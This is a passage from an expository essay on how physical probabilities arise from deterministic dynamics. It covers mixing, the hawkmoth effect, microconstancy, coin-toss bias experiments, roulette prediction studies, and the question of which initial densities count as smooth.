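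All of these distributions are concentrated on single points, but a distribution can fail to spread out evenly even if no single point has positive probability. Suppose an observer treats each binary digit of x as the toss of a biased coin, with a 90 percent probability of a 1. Deleting the first digit leaves this distribution unchanged, so it is invariant, and the right half of the interval always has a probability of 0.9. The doubling map is also mixing with respect to this distribution. All the probability lies on numbers whose digits are 90 percent ones, and these numbers have a total length of zero. Only the requirement of absolute continuity excludes this distribution, so the agreement among the other observers depends on that requirement as well as on the dynamics.

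Some physical systems mix very slowly or not at all. An integrable system has enough conserved quantities to make all its motions regular, as in an idealized solar system whose planets don't pull on one another. *On the foundations of statistical mechanics* (Baldovin, Gradenigo and colleagues, 2024) traces the modern study of nearly integrable systems to a numerical experiment published in 1955 by Fermi, Pasta, Ulam and Tsingou. The experiment simulated a chain of masses joined by slightly nonlinear springs, with all the energy starting in the slowest pattern of vibration. The energy moved into a few other patterns and then returned almost completely to the first, instead of spreading among all of them as expected.

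The Kolmogorov–Arnold–Moser theorem (1954–1963) helps to explain such behaviour. If a disturbance to an integrable system is small enough, most of the system's regular motions survive in a distorted form. The initial conditions for these motions have positive volume, so an ordinary smooth density assigns them some probability, and that part of the distribution never mixes with the rest.

Physicists disagree about how much this matters. According to Streater's *Classical and Quantum Probability* (1999), the Soviet physicist Nikolai Krylov suggested that statistical physics works exactly where the underlying dynamics are chaotic. Baldovin and colleagues also discuss the approach of the mathematician Aleksandr Khinchin, which does not require chaos. A quantity such as pressure averages over an enormous number of molecules and has nearly the same value in nearly all states with a given energy,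 so its time average is easy to predict even if the system as a whole mixes badly. This approach works for averages over many particles, but it wouldn't help with the third pair of rooms.

### When the law is slightly wrong

Everything so far assumes that the observers are using the true outcome function. In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) object that a tiny error in the law of motion can ruin the probabilities. They call this the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect, the popular name for sensitivity to initial conditions.

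Frigg and colleagues give the example of a fish population whose density, as a fraction of the maximum, changes from week to week. The forecaster uses the logistic map, but the true law has a small extra term that makes it a polynomial of degree four. From the same starting value, the two laws never differ by more than 0.005 after one week. Frigg and colleagues ran 1,024 closely spaced starting points through both laws and sorted the results into 32 bins. The two distributions overlapped fairly well after two weeks and after four. After eight weeks they hardly overlapped, so the forecaster gave almost no probability to the densities that actually occurred.

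They repeated this with 2,048 different starting distributions, and the forecaster's eight-week probabilities were about right in only a quarter of the cases. They also simulated casinos that set odds from the four-week forecasts, a point at which the distributions still look alike. Each casino started with £1,000,000 and took bets from gamblers who knew no more than it did. Most went bankrupt after a few rounds, and none lasted much beyond 40 rounds.

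Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, accept that errors in a model can matter more than errors in the initial conditions. For example, a week or more before Hurricane Sandy reached New York in 2012, the European weather centre's forecasts predicted landfall there, while the main American model predicted that the storm would go out to sea. Nabergall and colleagues deny, however, that mathematics shows such cases to be normal. Frigg and colleagues had appealed to structural stability. A law is structurally stable if, for every law close enough to it, a continuous deformation of the state space turns the trajectories of one into those of the other. Sensitivity to initial conditions, in its strong form, means that almost all nearby states end up far away, whereas a lack of structural stability means only that some laws arbitrarily close to the original have a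 different pattern of trajectories. Those laws may be very rare, and their predictions may barely differ from the original's. The standard definition of structural stability also covers only reversible maps, so it doesn't apply to the logistic map, which sends both 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.84.

This reply seems right about the theorems, and Frigg and colleagues had themselves said they knew of no rigorous proof for the general claim. The reply to the fish example is weaker. Nabergall and colleagues argue that a small one-step error is a poor test of whether two laws are similar, because you can add a small multiple of any function to a law and keep the error small, and because two functions can be close while their slopes are far apart. But in this example the slopes are close too, differing by at most 0.08 on curves whose slopes range from about −4 to 4. A better complaint is that the experiment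 used thousands of starting distributions but only one wrong law, so it can't show how often small errors in a law do this much damage.

Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reject the criticisms and restate the claim for models that lack structural stability. *Climate modelling and structural stability* notes that people now use the term "hawkmoth effect" broadly, for the combined effect of model error and a lack of structural stability on the usefulness of forecasts.

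The probabilities in the eight-week forecast still depend heavily on the narrow starting distribution, so observers with different initial densities would disagree even if they all used the true law. When Frigg and colleagues ran their example for longer, the two distributions began to look alike again by weeks 16 and 32, and both resembled the invariant distribution of the logistic map. They doubt that this happens in general, because it requires similar laws to have similar invariant distributions. They add that the climate is not stationary and so has no invariant distribution.

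Changing the map sometimes leaves the invariant distribution unchanged. The doubling map stretches the intervals from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1 so that each covers the whole range. If the dividing point is moved to 0.51, the uniform distribution is still exactly invariant. Suppose two forecasters start with the same density, a millionth wide, around 0.3, but one uses the doubling map and the other uses the altered map. After five steps the first expects a value near 0.6 and the second a value near 0.21, and their distributions don't overlap. After 30 steps both densities are within half a percent of uniform.

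More generally, fast mixing limits the damage. Let g be the invariant density of a slightly wrong version of the doubling map, and suppose that applying the right map to g for one step moves it by an area of at most ε. Over n steps these errors add up to at most nε. Meanwhile, the right map brings g to within TV(g)/2ⁿ of uniform. The area between g and the uniform density is therefore at most

nε + TV(g)/2ⁿ

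for every n. If ε is 0.001 and TV(g) is 1, taking n = 10 gives a limit of about 0.011. David Ruelle proved a much stronger result in 1997 for a class of systems that stretch and contract uniformly over the whole attractor. In these systems the physical measure changes smoothly as the law changes.

In the logistic map, by contrast, a tiny change to the formula can greatly change the long-run distribution. If the 4 in the formula is replaced with a suitable number about 0.0000006 smaller, a trajectory that starts at 1/2 returns there after 12 steps, and almost every other trajectory approaches the same cycle. Nine of the cycle's twelve values are below 0.1, so the long-run share of time spent below 0.1 rises from 20 percent to 75 percent. This cannot happen in the fish example because both of its laws send 1/2 exactly to 1 and then to 0, which rules out an attracting cycle.

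But a typical trajectory takes millions of steps to settle into the cycle, and until then its statistics are close to those of the original map. Real systems also have small disturbances that the law leaves out, and Streater suggests representing these with a random term. Here, random shocks of one part in a hundred thousand would be enough to keep knocking the state out of the cycle, and it would still spend about 20 percent of its time below 0.1.

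## Microconstancy and the range of initial states

A roulette wheel stops after a few seconds, so its stable probabilities can't come from long-run mixing. In *Probability Out Of Determinism*, the philosopher Michael Strevens describes the pattern that makes these probabilities stable, using terms from his 2003 book *Bigger than Chaos*.

The outcome function is microconstant for an outcome, such as red, if you can divide the range of initial conditions into small intervals that each contain about the same proportion of conditions producing that outcome. Strevens calls this proportion the strike ratio. An initial density is macroperiodic if it is nearly uniform over each of those intervals, however much it varies over the whole range.

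The intervals must be small, but not too small, because an interval of speeds narrower than the strip for a single pocket may produce only red or only black. The proportions of red and black also depend on which variable you use to measure the initial conditions.

### A wheel that is one-third red

On a wheel with 36 pockets of 10 degrees each, where every third pocket is red and the rest are black, each interval covers 30 degrees of turning, or one red pocket and two black ones, and the strike ratio for red is 1/3. Counting the colours as equally possible cases would give 1/2, so the 1/3 can't come from a symmetry between red and black.

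Write s for the strike ratio, and suppose that within any one interval the highest and lowest values of the density differ by at most a fraction ε of its average there. If the density were flat, red would get exactly the share s of the interval's probability. Red gets the most when the density has its highest value all over the red part and its lowest value everywhere else, and its share is then s + s(1 − s)ε. Red's smallest possible share is lower than s by the same amount. The probability of red is an average of its shares in all the intervals, so

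|P(red) − s| ≤ s(1 − s)ε.

If the density varies by 10 percent within each interval, the probability of red on this wheel is between 31.1 and 35.6 percent. If the proportion of red-producing conditions also varies from interval to interval, by up to η on either side of s, the error is at most ε/4 + η.

For the croupier whose pushes average 1,000 degrees per second with a standard deviation of 50, on a wheel that loses 100 degrees per second every second, the density varies by less than 5 percent in an average interval. It varies more in the tails, but they contain little probability. Red's probability is therefore within about 1.1 percentage points of one third.

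This guarantee requires both conditions. The bet that the wheel will turn more than fifteen laps has no strike ratio, because within nearly every small interval of speeds it either always wins or always loses. The croupier who is steady to within a fifth of a pocket has a microconstant wheel, but the density of their spin speeds is not macroperiodic. Such a density could still give red a probability of one third by coincidence, so macroperiodicity is sufficient for the result but not strictly necessary.

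Microconstancy can also fail at one end of the range. On the half-red wheel, the slowest strip of speeds produces black and is much wider than the red strip after it. Red therefore makes up only 29 percent of that pair, and very gentle spins favor black. By the tenth pair, red makes up more than 49 percent.

### From a proportion to a probability

So far the strike ratio is only a proportion of initial conditions. Strevens identifies it with the probability of red when the outcome function is microconstant and two further conditions hold. First, the starting speeds must form a macroperiodic set in nearly all long series of actual spins on wheels of the same type. Second, this pattern must be robust, meaning that the speeds would very likely have formed such a set in other long series that people could have run but didn't. The density of the starting speeds summarizes how often various speeds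 occur, and the definition uses no probability distribution over speeds.

Rosenthal drops the conditions on actual spins and defines the probability by the outcome function alone. Let S be the space of initial states, S_A the set of states that lead to outcome A, and μ ordinary length, area or volume. If there is a number p such that

μ(I ∩ S_A) / μ(I) ≈ p

for every interval I in S that is not too small (a square or cube if there are several variables), then A has the objective probability p. Rosenthal calls this the natural-range conception. He also puts it in terms of densities: A has probability p if every density that is nearly constant over intervals up to a certain size gives A a probability of about p.

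The qualifiers "not too small" and "about" cannot be eliminated. Rosenthal points out that there is no ideal case in which every interval contains exactly the proportion p. By Lebesgue's density theorem, as an interval shrinks around almost any point, the proportion inside it tends to 0 or to 1. However finely the colours alternate, a sufficiently small neighbourhood has only one colour.

The idea of ranges comes from von Kries, who used the term *Spielraum* (play, leeway or range). His example was a "push-game" much like Poincaré's wheel. According to Rosenthal, von Kries thought we assign probabilities only because our knowledge and control are limited, but the sizes of the ranges depend on the actual circumstances and not on anybody's opinion. Von Kries also considered continuous distributions over the initial conditions, so his treatment already contained both of Rosenthal's versions.

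Abrams (2012), in *Mechanistic Social Probability*, measures the ranges differently, by fitting the sizes of small regions called bubbles to croupiers' past spins rather than taking them from a speedometer. Each bubble contains some initial conditions that lead to the outcome and some that don't. The data are many natural collections of spins, each containing all the spins one croupier made over one period, on this wheel or on others with a similar range of speeds. The other wheels can even include those of old slot machines.

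Let p_b be the size assigned to a bubble b, and let E_b be the number of spins in the bubble divided by that size. Define E_a in the same way for a, the red-producing part of the bubble. The bubble-deviation is

|E_b − E_a| / p_b.

If 100 of a croupier's spins fall in a bubble and 40 of those fall in the part that produces red, the deviation is zero when that part has 40 percent of the bubble's size. A single assignment of sizes must make the deviations as small as possible across all the collections of spins, keep the bubbles small, and give red the same share of each bubble. If it does all this well enough, the probability of red is the total size of the regions that produce red. *Toward a Mechanistic Interpretation of Probability* (Abrams 2009) describes the required causal structure as a generalization of microconstancy.

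The three definitions agree about ordinary casinos but differ about a trickster who can control a half-red wheel finely enough to get red 75 percent of the time. For Strevens, red on the trickster's spins has no microconstant probability, although it may have a probability of about 0.75 that derives from a distribution over the trickster's speeds. Rosenthal's formula still gives one half, because the strips have not moved. Rosenthal admits that this is the wrong answer if the trick works reliably, and considers starting the experiment earlier, with the state of the trickster's body before the push. On Abrams's definition, the trickster's spins are one collection among many, so the probability stays near one half. But if every croupier in the area used the same skill in the same way, the best-fitting sizes would give red three quarters of each bubble, and its probability would be 0.75.

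None of the definitions gives a single spin a propensity of its own. As Rosenthal says, a single spin has one initial state, and only a type of spin has a range of them.

### Microconstancy and mixing

Mixing also leads to microconstancy. If the possible states are divided into finitely many small cells, the proportion of each cell's initial conditions that lead to a region B tends to μ(B) as time passes, where μ is now the invariant distribution. Because there are finitely many cells, the proportion is eventually close to μ(B) in all of them and stays close. The outcome "in B after n steps" is then microconstant at the scale of those cells, with strike ratio μ(B). After ten steps of the doubling map, for example, exactly half of every interval of length 1/1,024 leads to the right half of the unit interval.

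Mixing guarantees that this time will come, but not that it will come soon. In the earlier example of two rooms, the state changes sides only when a chaotic number falls below about one millionth. This system is mixing, but after 1,000 steps about 99.9 percent of the initial conditions in any small region of the left room still lead to the left room, compared with only about 0.1 percent in any small region of the right room, so the outcome "left after 1,000 steps" is far from microconstant.

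The roulette wheel is the opposite case. It is microconstant for red, but it isn't mixing, because once it stops, it keeps showing the same colour.

The wheel does have a kind of independence between one spin and the next. If two outcome functions are microconstant and the joint density over the two initial conditions is smooth, the outcomes are nearly independent even when the initial conditions are strongly correlated. Schwarz, in *Notes on Strevens, Bigger than Chaos*, credits the basic result to Hopf. Suppose that the speeds of successive pushes by the croupier with the standard deviation of 50 degrees per second have a correlation of 0.9. Someone who knew the first speed exactly could predict the second with a standard deviation of about 22 degrees per second. On the half-red wheel that is still about 22 pockets, so this person's probability of red on the second spin would be within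 one percentage point of one half.

### Molecules and rabbits

In *How Are the Sciences of Complex Systems Possible?*, Strevens uses this independence to explain why simple laws can describe a gas or a population of animals. He calls the many parts of such a system enions. An enion is mostly unaffected by the others, but occasionally an encounter changes its state drastically, as when one molecule collides with another or an animal meets a fox.

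Suppose that every rabbit has a 25 percent probability of dying within a month, and that each surviving female has two young on average. Out of 10,000 rabbits, about 2,500 die. Half of the remaining 7,500 are female and produce about 7,500 young, so the population grows to about 15,000. If the deaths are independent, their number has a standard deviation of only about 43, and the growth rate is close to 50 percent every month, which we can predict without tracking individual rabbits.

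In general, let X be the present large-scale state and Y a later one, and write y = (y₁, y₂, …) for the detailed states of all the enions. Then

P(Y | X) = Σ P(y₁ | X) P(y₂ | X) …,

where the sum runs over every detailed state y that amounts to Y. The formula assumes that each enion's probability depends only on the large-scale state, and that the enions are independent of one another.

Both assumptions look false, as Strevens himself stresses. Of two equally healthy rabbits, one may die just because it started the day in the wrong place, and what happens to one rabbit affects the others. Independence matters a great deal. If a disease had a 25 percent chance of reaching the warren and killed every rabbit when it did, each rabbit would still have a 25 percent probability of dying, but the population would never fall by a quarter. James Clerk Maxwell, who introduced this kind of reasoning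 for gases in the 1860s, said it worked as long as one made no "personal enquiries" of the molecules.

Strevens answers the point about position by treating a rabbit's starting position like the speed of a push. The 25 percent probability applies to a large class of rabbits, not to one rabbit in one spot. If the outcome function for death within a month is microconstant, the distribution of starting positions can change from month to month without changing the probability, as long as the distribution stays smooth. The strike ratio may still depend on large-scale facts such as the number of foxes.

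His answer about independence uses two coins that collide in mid-air. Each point on a plot represents a pair of spin rates, one for each coin, and is shaded if both coins land the same way up. If the coins don't touch, the plot is a chessboard, half of it shaded. If they collide, and each coin's new rate of spin is a weighted sum of the two old ones, the collision skews and stretches the chessboard. Half of every small region is still shaded, so the two outcomes are still independent. Most real interactions are not linear in this way, but if they are nearly linear over small ranges, each small patch of the plot still looks like a skewed chessboard.

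One exception would be a collision that left both coins with the average of their two rates of spin, because they would then always land the same way up. Strevens says that such exceptions don't arise when collisions magnify small differences, as they do in a chaotic system, so this sensitivity helps to produce simple laws, although it seemed to rule them out.

This shows that parts can interact strongly and still be statistically independent. The coins' outcomes are independent because the coins still make many half-turns after they collide. The disease, however, kills the second rabbit for the same reason as the first, and no later process makes their fates independent. Whether real ecosystems are more like the coins or the disease is an empirical question. Strevens claims to have shown the required linearity only for idealized molecular collisions, and calls its application to predators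 and prey largely "a matter of faith".

Schwarz thinks the results on interacting processes may be the book's most important technical contribution, but he finds the derivations for real systems sketchy, especially for rabbits. He doubts that they could be completed even in principle, because no precise laws describe how individual rabbits behave and no ecosystem is isolated. He would require less of the probabilities, since a model that treats the rabbits as independent can capture a robust pattern in the population without being exactly true of the rabbits.

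Abrams extends the idea to people. In a sample of about 800 Seattle children, 23.3 percent of those from the poorest quarter of households later joined a gang, compared with 12.7 percent of those from the richest quarter. Family income doesn't determine whether any one child joins. Abrams suggests that a child and its surroundings are like a wheel, where thousands of small circumstances act as the push and background conditions such as income alter the sizes of the pockets. Nobody can plot the outcome function of a childhood, and part of Abrams's argument for the proposal is that nothing else explains why such frequencies are stable.

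### Regularities without laws

If so many different pushes give the same frequencies, perhaps many different laws of motion would too. In *Stable regularities without governing laws?*, Filomeno goes further and asks whether stable patterns could arise in a world with no governing laws. The question matters most to followers of David Hume, who hold that laws of nature only summarize what happens. If laws don't make anything happen, the regularity of the world can look like an enormous coincidence.

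Filomeno argues that microconstancy needs only sensitivity to initial conditions and a suitable symmetry. For example, a roulette wheel's colours alternate in the outcome function because the wheel takes about the same time to turn through each pocket, whatever the exact law of friction. The sensitivity doesn't have to be exponential, as the wheel and the asteroids show.

Whether a wheel is microconstant can depend on the details of the law governing its motion. Filomeno thinks a wobbling wheel would still be microconstant, while Strevens thinks it quite possibly would not be. Which of them is right depends on the kind of wobble. If the wobble only makes the drag vary with the wheel's position, as in Hopf's example, the wheel remains microconstant, though the strike ratio may change. If the wobble gets much worse as the wheel slows down, the proportions can differ from one lap to another,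 and then there is no single strike ratio.

In the second step, Filomeno replaces the dynamics with pure chance, so that there are no laws and the state at each moment is independent of the state at every other moment. Such a process is even more disorderly than a mixing system, so Filomeno concludes that it can take the place of chaos in the argument. Initial conditions that arise at random will also tend to have a smooth distribution. The symmetries might come from the structure of space.

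But a die has fixed probabilities, so repeated rolls produce stable frequencies by the law of large numbers, even without microconstancy. Filomeno sees a tension in assuming a fixed distribution in a lawless world and suggests making it uniform, which is a much stronger assumption than the smooth density Poincaré needed. The wheel is also a problem, because it has to keep its shape and colours throughout the spin. If each state of the world were independent of the one before, no wheel would last a single turn. Filomeno concedes that the stable properties in the argument may not be entirely free of dynamics, but thinks a Humean should still prefer a few of them to a complete set of governing laws.

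## What measured coin tosses and roulette spins show

Coin tosses are relatively easy to check against measurements, because their equations of motion are simple and people have filmed and counted many of them. *The Probability of Heads* (Keller, 1986) works out the outcome function for an idealized coin. The coin is infinitely thin, starts flat with heads up, and spins end over end about a horizontal axis. It meets no air resistance and lands without bouncing, as it would in sand or mud.

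If the coin leaves with upward speed U, it returns to its starting height after 2U/g seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If it makes A turns per second, the total number of turns is

N = 2AU/g.

The coin ends heads up if N is within a quarter turn of a whole number, and tails up otherwise. On a graph of spin rate A against upward speed U, all tosses with the same N lie on a hyperbola, so heads and tails alternate in curved bands. At a given U, each band above the lowest covers a range of g/(4U) in A, so the bands get narrower as U grows. Similarly, they get narrower in U as A grows.

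Keller then locates real tosses on this graph. A coin that rises one foot leaves the hand at about 8 feet per second and is in the air for half a second. The statistician Persi Diaconis used a stroboscope to measure the spin of typical tosses and found about 38 turns per second, or 19 turns in half a second. At that upward speed, a band is one turn per second wide, which is less than 3 percent of the spin rate. With the spin rate fixed, a coin that rises about five-eighths of an inch higher lands the other way up.

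Keller proves that if you shift any continuous density over U and A towards higher and higher speeds, the probability of heads tends to one half. This happens because neighbouring bands have equal widths. Symmetry alone can't explain it, since the coin always starts heads up. As with the roulette wheel, the probability is already close to one half at finite speeds. If N is normally distributed over a person's tosses, with a mean of 19 and a standard deviation of at least one turn (about 5 percent of the mean), the probability of heads is within 5 parts in 100 million of one half.

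### The side that starts up

People rarely toss a coin perfectly end over end. The thumb usually also gives it some spin about the axis through the centers of its two faces, and the coin wobbles. In a 2007 paper, *Dynamical Bias in the Coin Toss*, Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery showed that this wobble makes the coin more likely to land with the same side up as when it was tossed.

Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, a psychologist who later helped test the prediction, says on the blog Bayesian Spectacles that he found it counterintuitive, since a coin can't remember which side it started on. *Why a Flipped Coin Favors the Side It Started On* (2026), a tutorial on the same blog, explains the geometry with two arrows. The first sticks straight up out of the coin's upper face at the start. The second represents the coin's angular momentum, and its direction stays fixed throughout the flight.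 The first arrow circles around the second, always at the same angle ψ to it.

In a perfect end-over-end toss, ψ is 90 degrees. The first arrow then passes through straight up and straight down, and points upwards half the time. If ψ is 60 degrees, the arrow still starts straight up, but at its lowest it points only 30 degrees below the horizontal. It therefore spends more than half of each circuit pointing upwards. If θ is how far round the circle the arrow has gone, its upward component is

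cos²ψ + sin²ψ cos θ,

and the starting side is up whenever this is positive. For a vigorous toss, small differences in the launch and the catch spread θ almost evenly around the circle. The probability that the coin lands on its starting side is then the share of the circle on which the expression is positive:

p(ψ) = 1/2 + (1/π) arcsin(cot²ψ),

for ψ between 45 and 135 degrees. This gives 50.2 percent at 85 degrees, 51.0 percent at 80 and 60.8 percent at 60. Below 45 degrees the coin wobbles but never turns over. Diaconis, Holmes and Montgomery filmed 27 tosses with a high-speed camera to measure the angle, and predicted that people's coins would land on the starting side about 51 percent of the time.

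"I don't care how vigorously you throw it, you can't toss a coin fairly," Diaconis told Science News. Tossing harder makes θ advance faster, which spreads it more evenly, but it doesn't change ψ.

During the flight, ψ behaves like the conserved quantities that survive mixing. If k(ψ) is the density over the angle, then for fast tosses

P(same side) = ∫ p(ψ) k(ψ) dψ.

The dynamics fix p(ψ), and almost any smooth density over U and A leads to it. But k(ψ) depends on how the person tosses, and greater speed does not remove it from the formula. In Strevens's terms, the strike ratio for "same side" varies with the angle, so no single strike ratio holds across the whole range of initial conditions.

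### 350,757 tosses

Earlier experimenters had tossed coins thousands of times, mostly without recording which side started up. Janet Larwood and Priscilla Ku recorded it for 20,000 tosses each. Larwood always started with heads up and got 10,231 heads, which is more than three standard errors above half. Ku always started with tails up and got 10,014 tails, which is well within the range expected by chance.

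*Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Same Side They Started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test. Forty-eight people, many of them in "marathons" of up to 12 hours, tossed coins of 44 kinds. In each run of about 100 tosses, they picked the first starting side at random or by an algorithm, then started each later toss from the side that had just landed up. They caught the coin by hand, repeated any toss they dropped, and filmed themselves.

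The coins landed on the starting side 178,079 times out of 350,757, or 50.8 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 50.6 to 50.9. They landed heads 175,421 times, or 50.0 percent, with an interval from 49.8 to 50.2.

The interval for the starting side is too narrow because it treats all tossers as alike. Individual results ranged from 48.7 to 60.1 percent. When Bartoš and colleagues allowed for differences between people, they estimated an average of 51.0 percent, with an interval from 50.5 to 51.5 and a standard deviation between people of 1.6 percentage points. Ten of the 48 tossers were below 50 percent, but all ten of their intervals include 50, so there is no good evidence that anyone favours the opposite side, a bias the wobble model rules out. Wobble alone could explain the highest result only if that person's angle were about 61 degrees on every toss, or varied in a way that had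 the same effect.

The bias also shrank with practice. Bartoš and colleagues estimate that the same-side rate began at 51.5 percent and that about 10,000 tosses, or ten hours of tossing, might nearly eliminate the bias. People may learn to toss with less wobble, though tiredness or fading attention could also explain the decline. The four people with results above 53 percent had each made fewer than 4,000 tosses, and leaving them out lowers the overall rate to 50.6 percent.

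The main weakness is that the tossers knew the hypothesis, so some could have influenced the results, though Bartoš and colleagues think this unlikely. The videos were also too poor to measure how much the coins wobbled, so the test confirms the predicted size of the bias more directly than its cause. In an informal replication, 820 people made ten tosses each and got the starting side 50.9 percent of the time. That is only 1.6 standard errors above half, so it adds little evidence by itself. Viechtbauer and Pawel each reanalysed the large data set by other methods in 2024, and both still found the bias.

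An observer who sees the starting face should therefore give it a probability above one half. About 51 percent is reasonable for an unknown tosser, a little more for a beginner, and a little less for someone who has just practised for ten hours. Bartoš and colleagues calculate that someone who knew the starting side would win $19 on average over a thousand one-dollar bets at even odds.

Now take an observer who can't see the starting face and gives heads a probability q of being up at the start. If p is the probability of landing on the starting side, and it is the same for both faces, then

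P(heads) = 1/2 + (2q − 1)(p − 1/2).

If q is one half, the probability of heads is also one half, however much the coin wobbles. The dynamics don't determine q, but they make it matter very little, because p is close to one half. With p at 50.8 percent, an observer who is certain about the starting face gives heads a probability only 0.8 percentage points away from the one given by an observer who has no idea. As the coin goes faster, the influence of its exact speed soon becomes too small to measure, but this gap stays the same.

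Each toss in the experiment started with the coin as it had landed on the previous toss, so consecutive tosses showed the same face slightly more than half the time. Anyone who always tosses the coin again as it lies will produce the same weak dependence between tosses.

### A machine that always tosses heads

The coin-tossing machine that Harvard engineers built for Diaconis could produce heads every time (Mathematical Association of America, 2009). When it launched the coin in the same way, the coin landed in the same way (Texas Public Radio, *The not so random coin toss*, 2004). The machine's launches varied so little that they all fell within one band.

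We can work out how steady such a machine would have to be. Take Keller's coin without wobble, and suppose that the number of turns N is normally distributed around 19 with a standard deviation of σ turns. An average of exactly 19 puts the centre of the distribution in the middle of a heads band, which is the best case for heads. As long as σ is at least a quarter of a turn, the probability of heads exceeds one half by about

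(2/π) e^(−2π²σ²).

This excess collapses very quickly as σ grows:

| Standard deviation of N | Share of 19 turns | Probability of heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 turn | 0.5% | 98.8% |
| 1/4 turn | 1.3% | 68.5% |
| 1/2 turn | 2.6% | 50.5% |
| 1 turn | 5.3% | 50.0% |

The same table applies to an ordinary hand toss if an observer measures the launch. An observer who used a fast camera to work out the number of turns, N, to within a tenth of a turn could call nearly every toss whose predicted N fell in the middle of a band. With an uncertainty of a full turn, the observer would do no better than someone who hadn't looked. So people agree on one half only if their information about the launch is coarser than the bands. Cutting the uncertainty from 5 percent to half a percent is enough to turn useless predictions into almost perfect ones.

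### Betting after the launch

Roulette players can make measurements of this kind because casinos traditionally accept bets for some time after the ball and wheel start moving. Small and Tse (2012), in *Predicting the outcome of roulette*, tried to exploit this on a casino-grade European wheel. The ball runs around a fixed sloping track in one direction while the wheel, which has 37 numbered pockets, turns in the other. A random bet loses 2.7 percent of the stake on average.

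Their model follows the ball until it hits one of the metal deflectors above the wheel. At first the ball presses against the outer rim and slows at a steady rate. On a level table it always leaves the rim at the same speed, which depends only on the radius and slope of the track, so a harder launch only makes it leave later. A few timings of the ball and the wheel are enough to estimate when the ball will leave the rim and which part of the wheel will be below it when it reaches the deflectors. Measurement errors grow only linearly or quadratically up to that point, and Small and Tse treat the bounces after it as random.

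A roulette player can watch the ball for a few laps and predict from its later state, when much less motion is left to magnify any error. Poincaré had assumed that nobody could measure the push finely enough to predict the colour, but this method doesn't require measuring the push.

With hand timing, Small and Tse named the correct half of the wheel in 13 of 22 trials, a return of 18 percent at casino odds. Twenty-two trials are too few to support the expected return of "at least 18%" that they report in their abstract. The standard error of the return is about 21 percentage points, and a random guesser betting on 18 of the 37 pockets would do at least as well about 22 percent of the time (Small and Tse put the figure below 15 percent). They also named the exact pocket three times, which would happen by luck about 2 percent of the time.

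They then mounted a camera above the wheel and recorded 700 spins. The ball landed in the predicted pocket more often than chance would easily explain, and less often in a pocket a quarter of the wheel earlier. For 30 of the 37 possible distances between prediction and result, the frequency was within the 90 percent range for pure chance. If only chance were at work, we would expect about 33 to be within it. The bounces had destroyed most of the information, though probably not all of it.

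Others have reported larger gains. In 1969 Edward Thorp, who had worked on the problem with Claude Shannon, claimed an expected return of 15 percent on slightly tilted wheels, or 44 percent with a pocket-sized computer. Thorp found a tilt of 0.2 degrees, enough to make the ball leave the rim mostly from one side, on about a third of the Las Vegas wheels he studied. In the late 1970s the physicists Doyne Farmer and Norman Packard took a computer hidden in a shoe to Las Vegas casinos. In 2004 police arrested three gamblers who had won £1.3 million at the Ritz in London, apparently with a laser scanner and mobile phones, but they had broken no law and kept the money.

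Joseph Jagger, an English mechanic, is said to have beaten the roulette tables at Monte Carlo in 1873 without predicting any single spin. In one version of the story, his assistants recorded the results of six wheels for five weeks and found that each wheel favoured certain numbers. They had learned about each wheel's outcome function without learning the initial conditions of any spin. Everyone who knew about a wheel's defect could agree on the resulting probabilities, however little they knew about the next launch.

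The measurement precision a player needs depends on the bet as well as the wheel. If Small and Tse's rate of 13 in 22 were their true success rate, it would correspond to a bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of about 11 pockets. That is precise enough to make money betting on half the wheel, a block of 18 neighbouring pockets. But red and black alternate around the wheel, apart from the green zero, so the same player's probability of red would stay within half a percentage point of 18/37, and a bet on red would still lose money.

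## Which densities count as smooth, and in which variables

The method of arbitrary functions has always required some restriction on the functions. *Quantum Probability via the Method of Arbitrary Functions* (2024), for example, states Poincaré's result for any "smooth enough" distribution over the roulette wheel's starting speed. Without that restriction, you can find a density that gives red any probability you choose.

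### A density that makes red certain

The croupier's pushes on the half-red wheel average 1,000 degrees per second, with a standard deviation of 50. Near the average, each strip of speeds that leads to a single pocket is 1 degree per second wide. Setting the bell-shaped density over the total angle to zero wherever the wheel would stop on black, and doubling it wherever the wheel would stop on red, makes red certain and keeps the area under the curve at one. Multiplying the original density by 1.5 on red and by 0.5 on black instead gives red a probability of 75 percent.

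The doctored density has almost the same average and standard deviation as the original, and the probability that the total angle falls below any given value changes by at most about 0.4 percentage points. A casino that recorded speeds to the nearest 10 degrees per second could hardly tell the two densities apart from those records, though it would soon notice the excess of red. In the pairing argument, the densities differ in their total variation. The doctored density rises and falls at every red pocket, so its total variation is about 0.2 per degree and the error bound (w/4) · TV(f) is 0.5, which allows any probability of red from 0 to 1.

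Such a density can be reasonable because, as Gallow points out, people may have evidence about how a spin will end. If an observer starts with the bell curve and then learns from a reliable witness that the wheel stopped on red, the observer's new density over the speeds is exactly the doctored one. So a rule against jagged densities can apply only to people who lack such evidence.

These densities are also fragile. Suppose the croupier's speeds follow the doctored density, but each push also gets a small random disturbance with a standard deviation of half a degree per second. Red's probability drops from 100 percent to about 62 percent. If the standard deviation is 1 degree per second, a thousandth of the average speed, it drops to 50.3 percent. With the original bell curve, the same disturbances leave red's probability at one half. Rosenthal takes this fragility as a sign that a density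 of this sort would need some physical influence to keep it stable, but doubts that fragility can justify excluding such densities in the first place. What counts as a small change to a density depends on how we measure the distance between densities, and someone could choose an eccentric measure.

### Stretching the red speeds

A similar problem affects smoothness itself, because a density can be smooth in one variable and jagged in another. Write θ for the total angle in degrees, and define a new variable u that grows by 2/3 for every degree of black and by 4/3 for every degree of red. A black pocket then takes up 6⅔ units of u, a red pocket takes up 13⅓, and the pair still takes up 20. If the density over u is uniform across a whole number of pairs, the probability of red is

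13⅓ / 20 = 2/3.

The formula that connects θ to the ordinary speed V also turns u into a kind of speed, V* = √(2δu). Rosenthal calls such a distorted quantity "angular* velocity". Near 1,000 degrees per second, V* never differs from V by more than a third of a degree per second. But the values that yield red take up two thirds of every small range of V*, so the wheel is microconstant in V* with a strike ratio of 2/3, and any density that is smooth in V* gives red a probability of about 2/3. With stretching factors of 2p on red and 2(1 − p) on black, we can give red any probability p.

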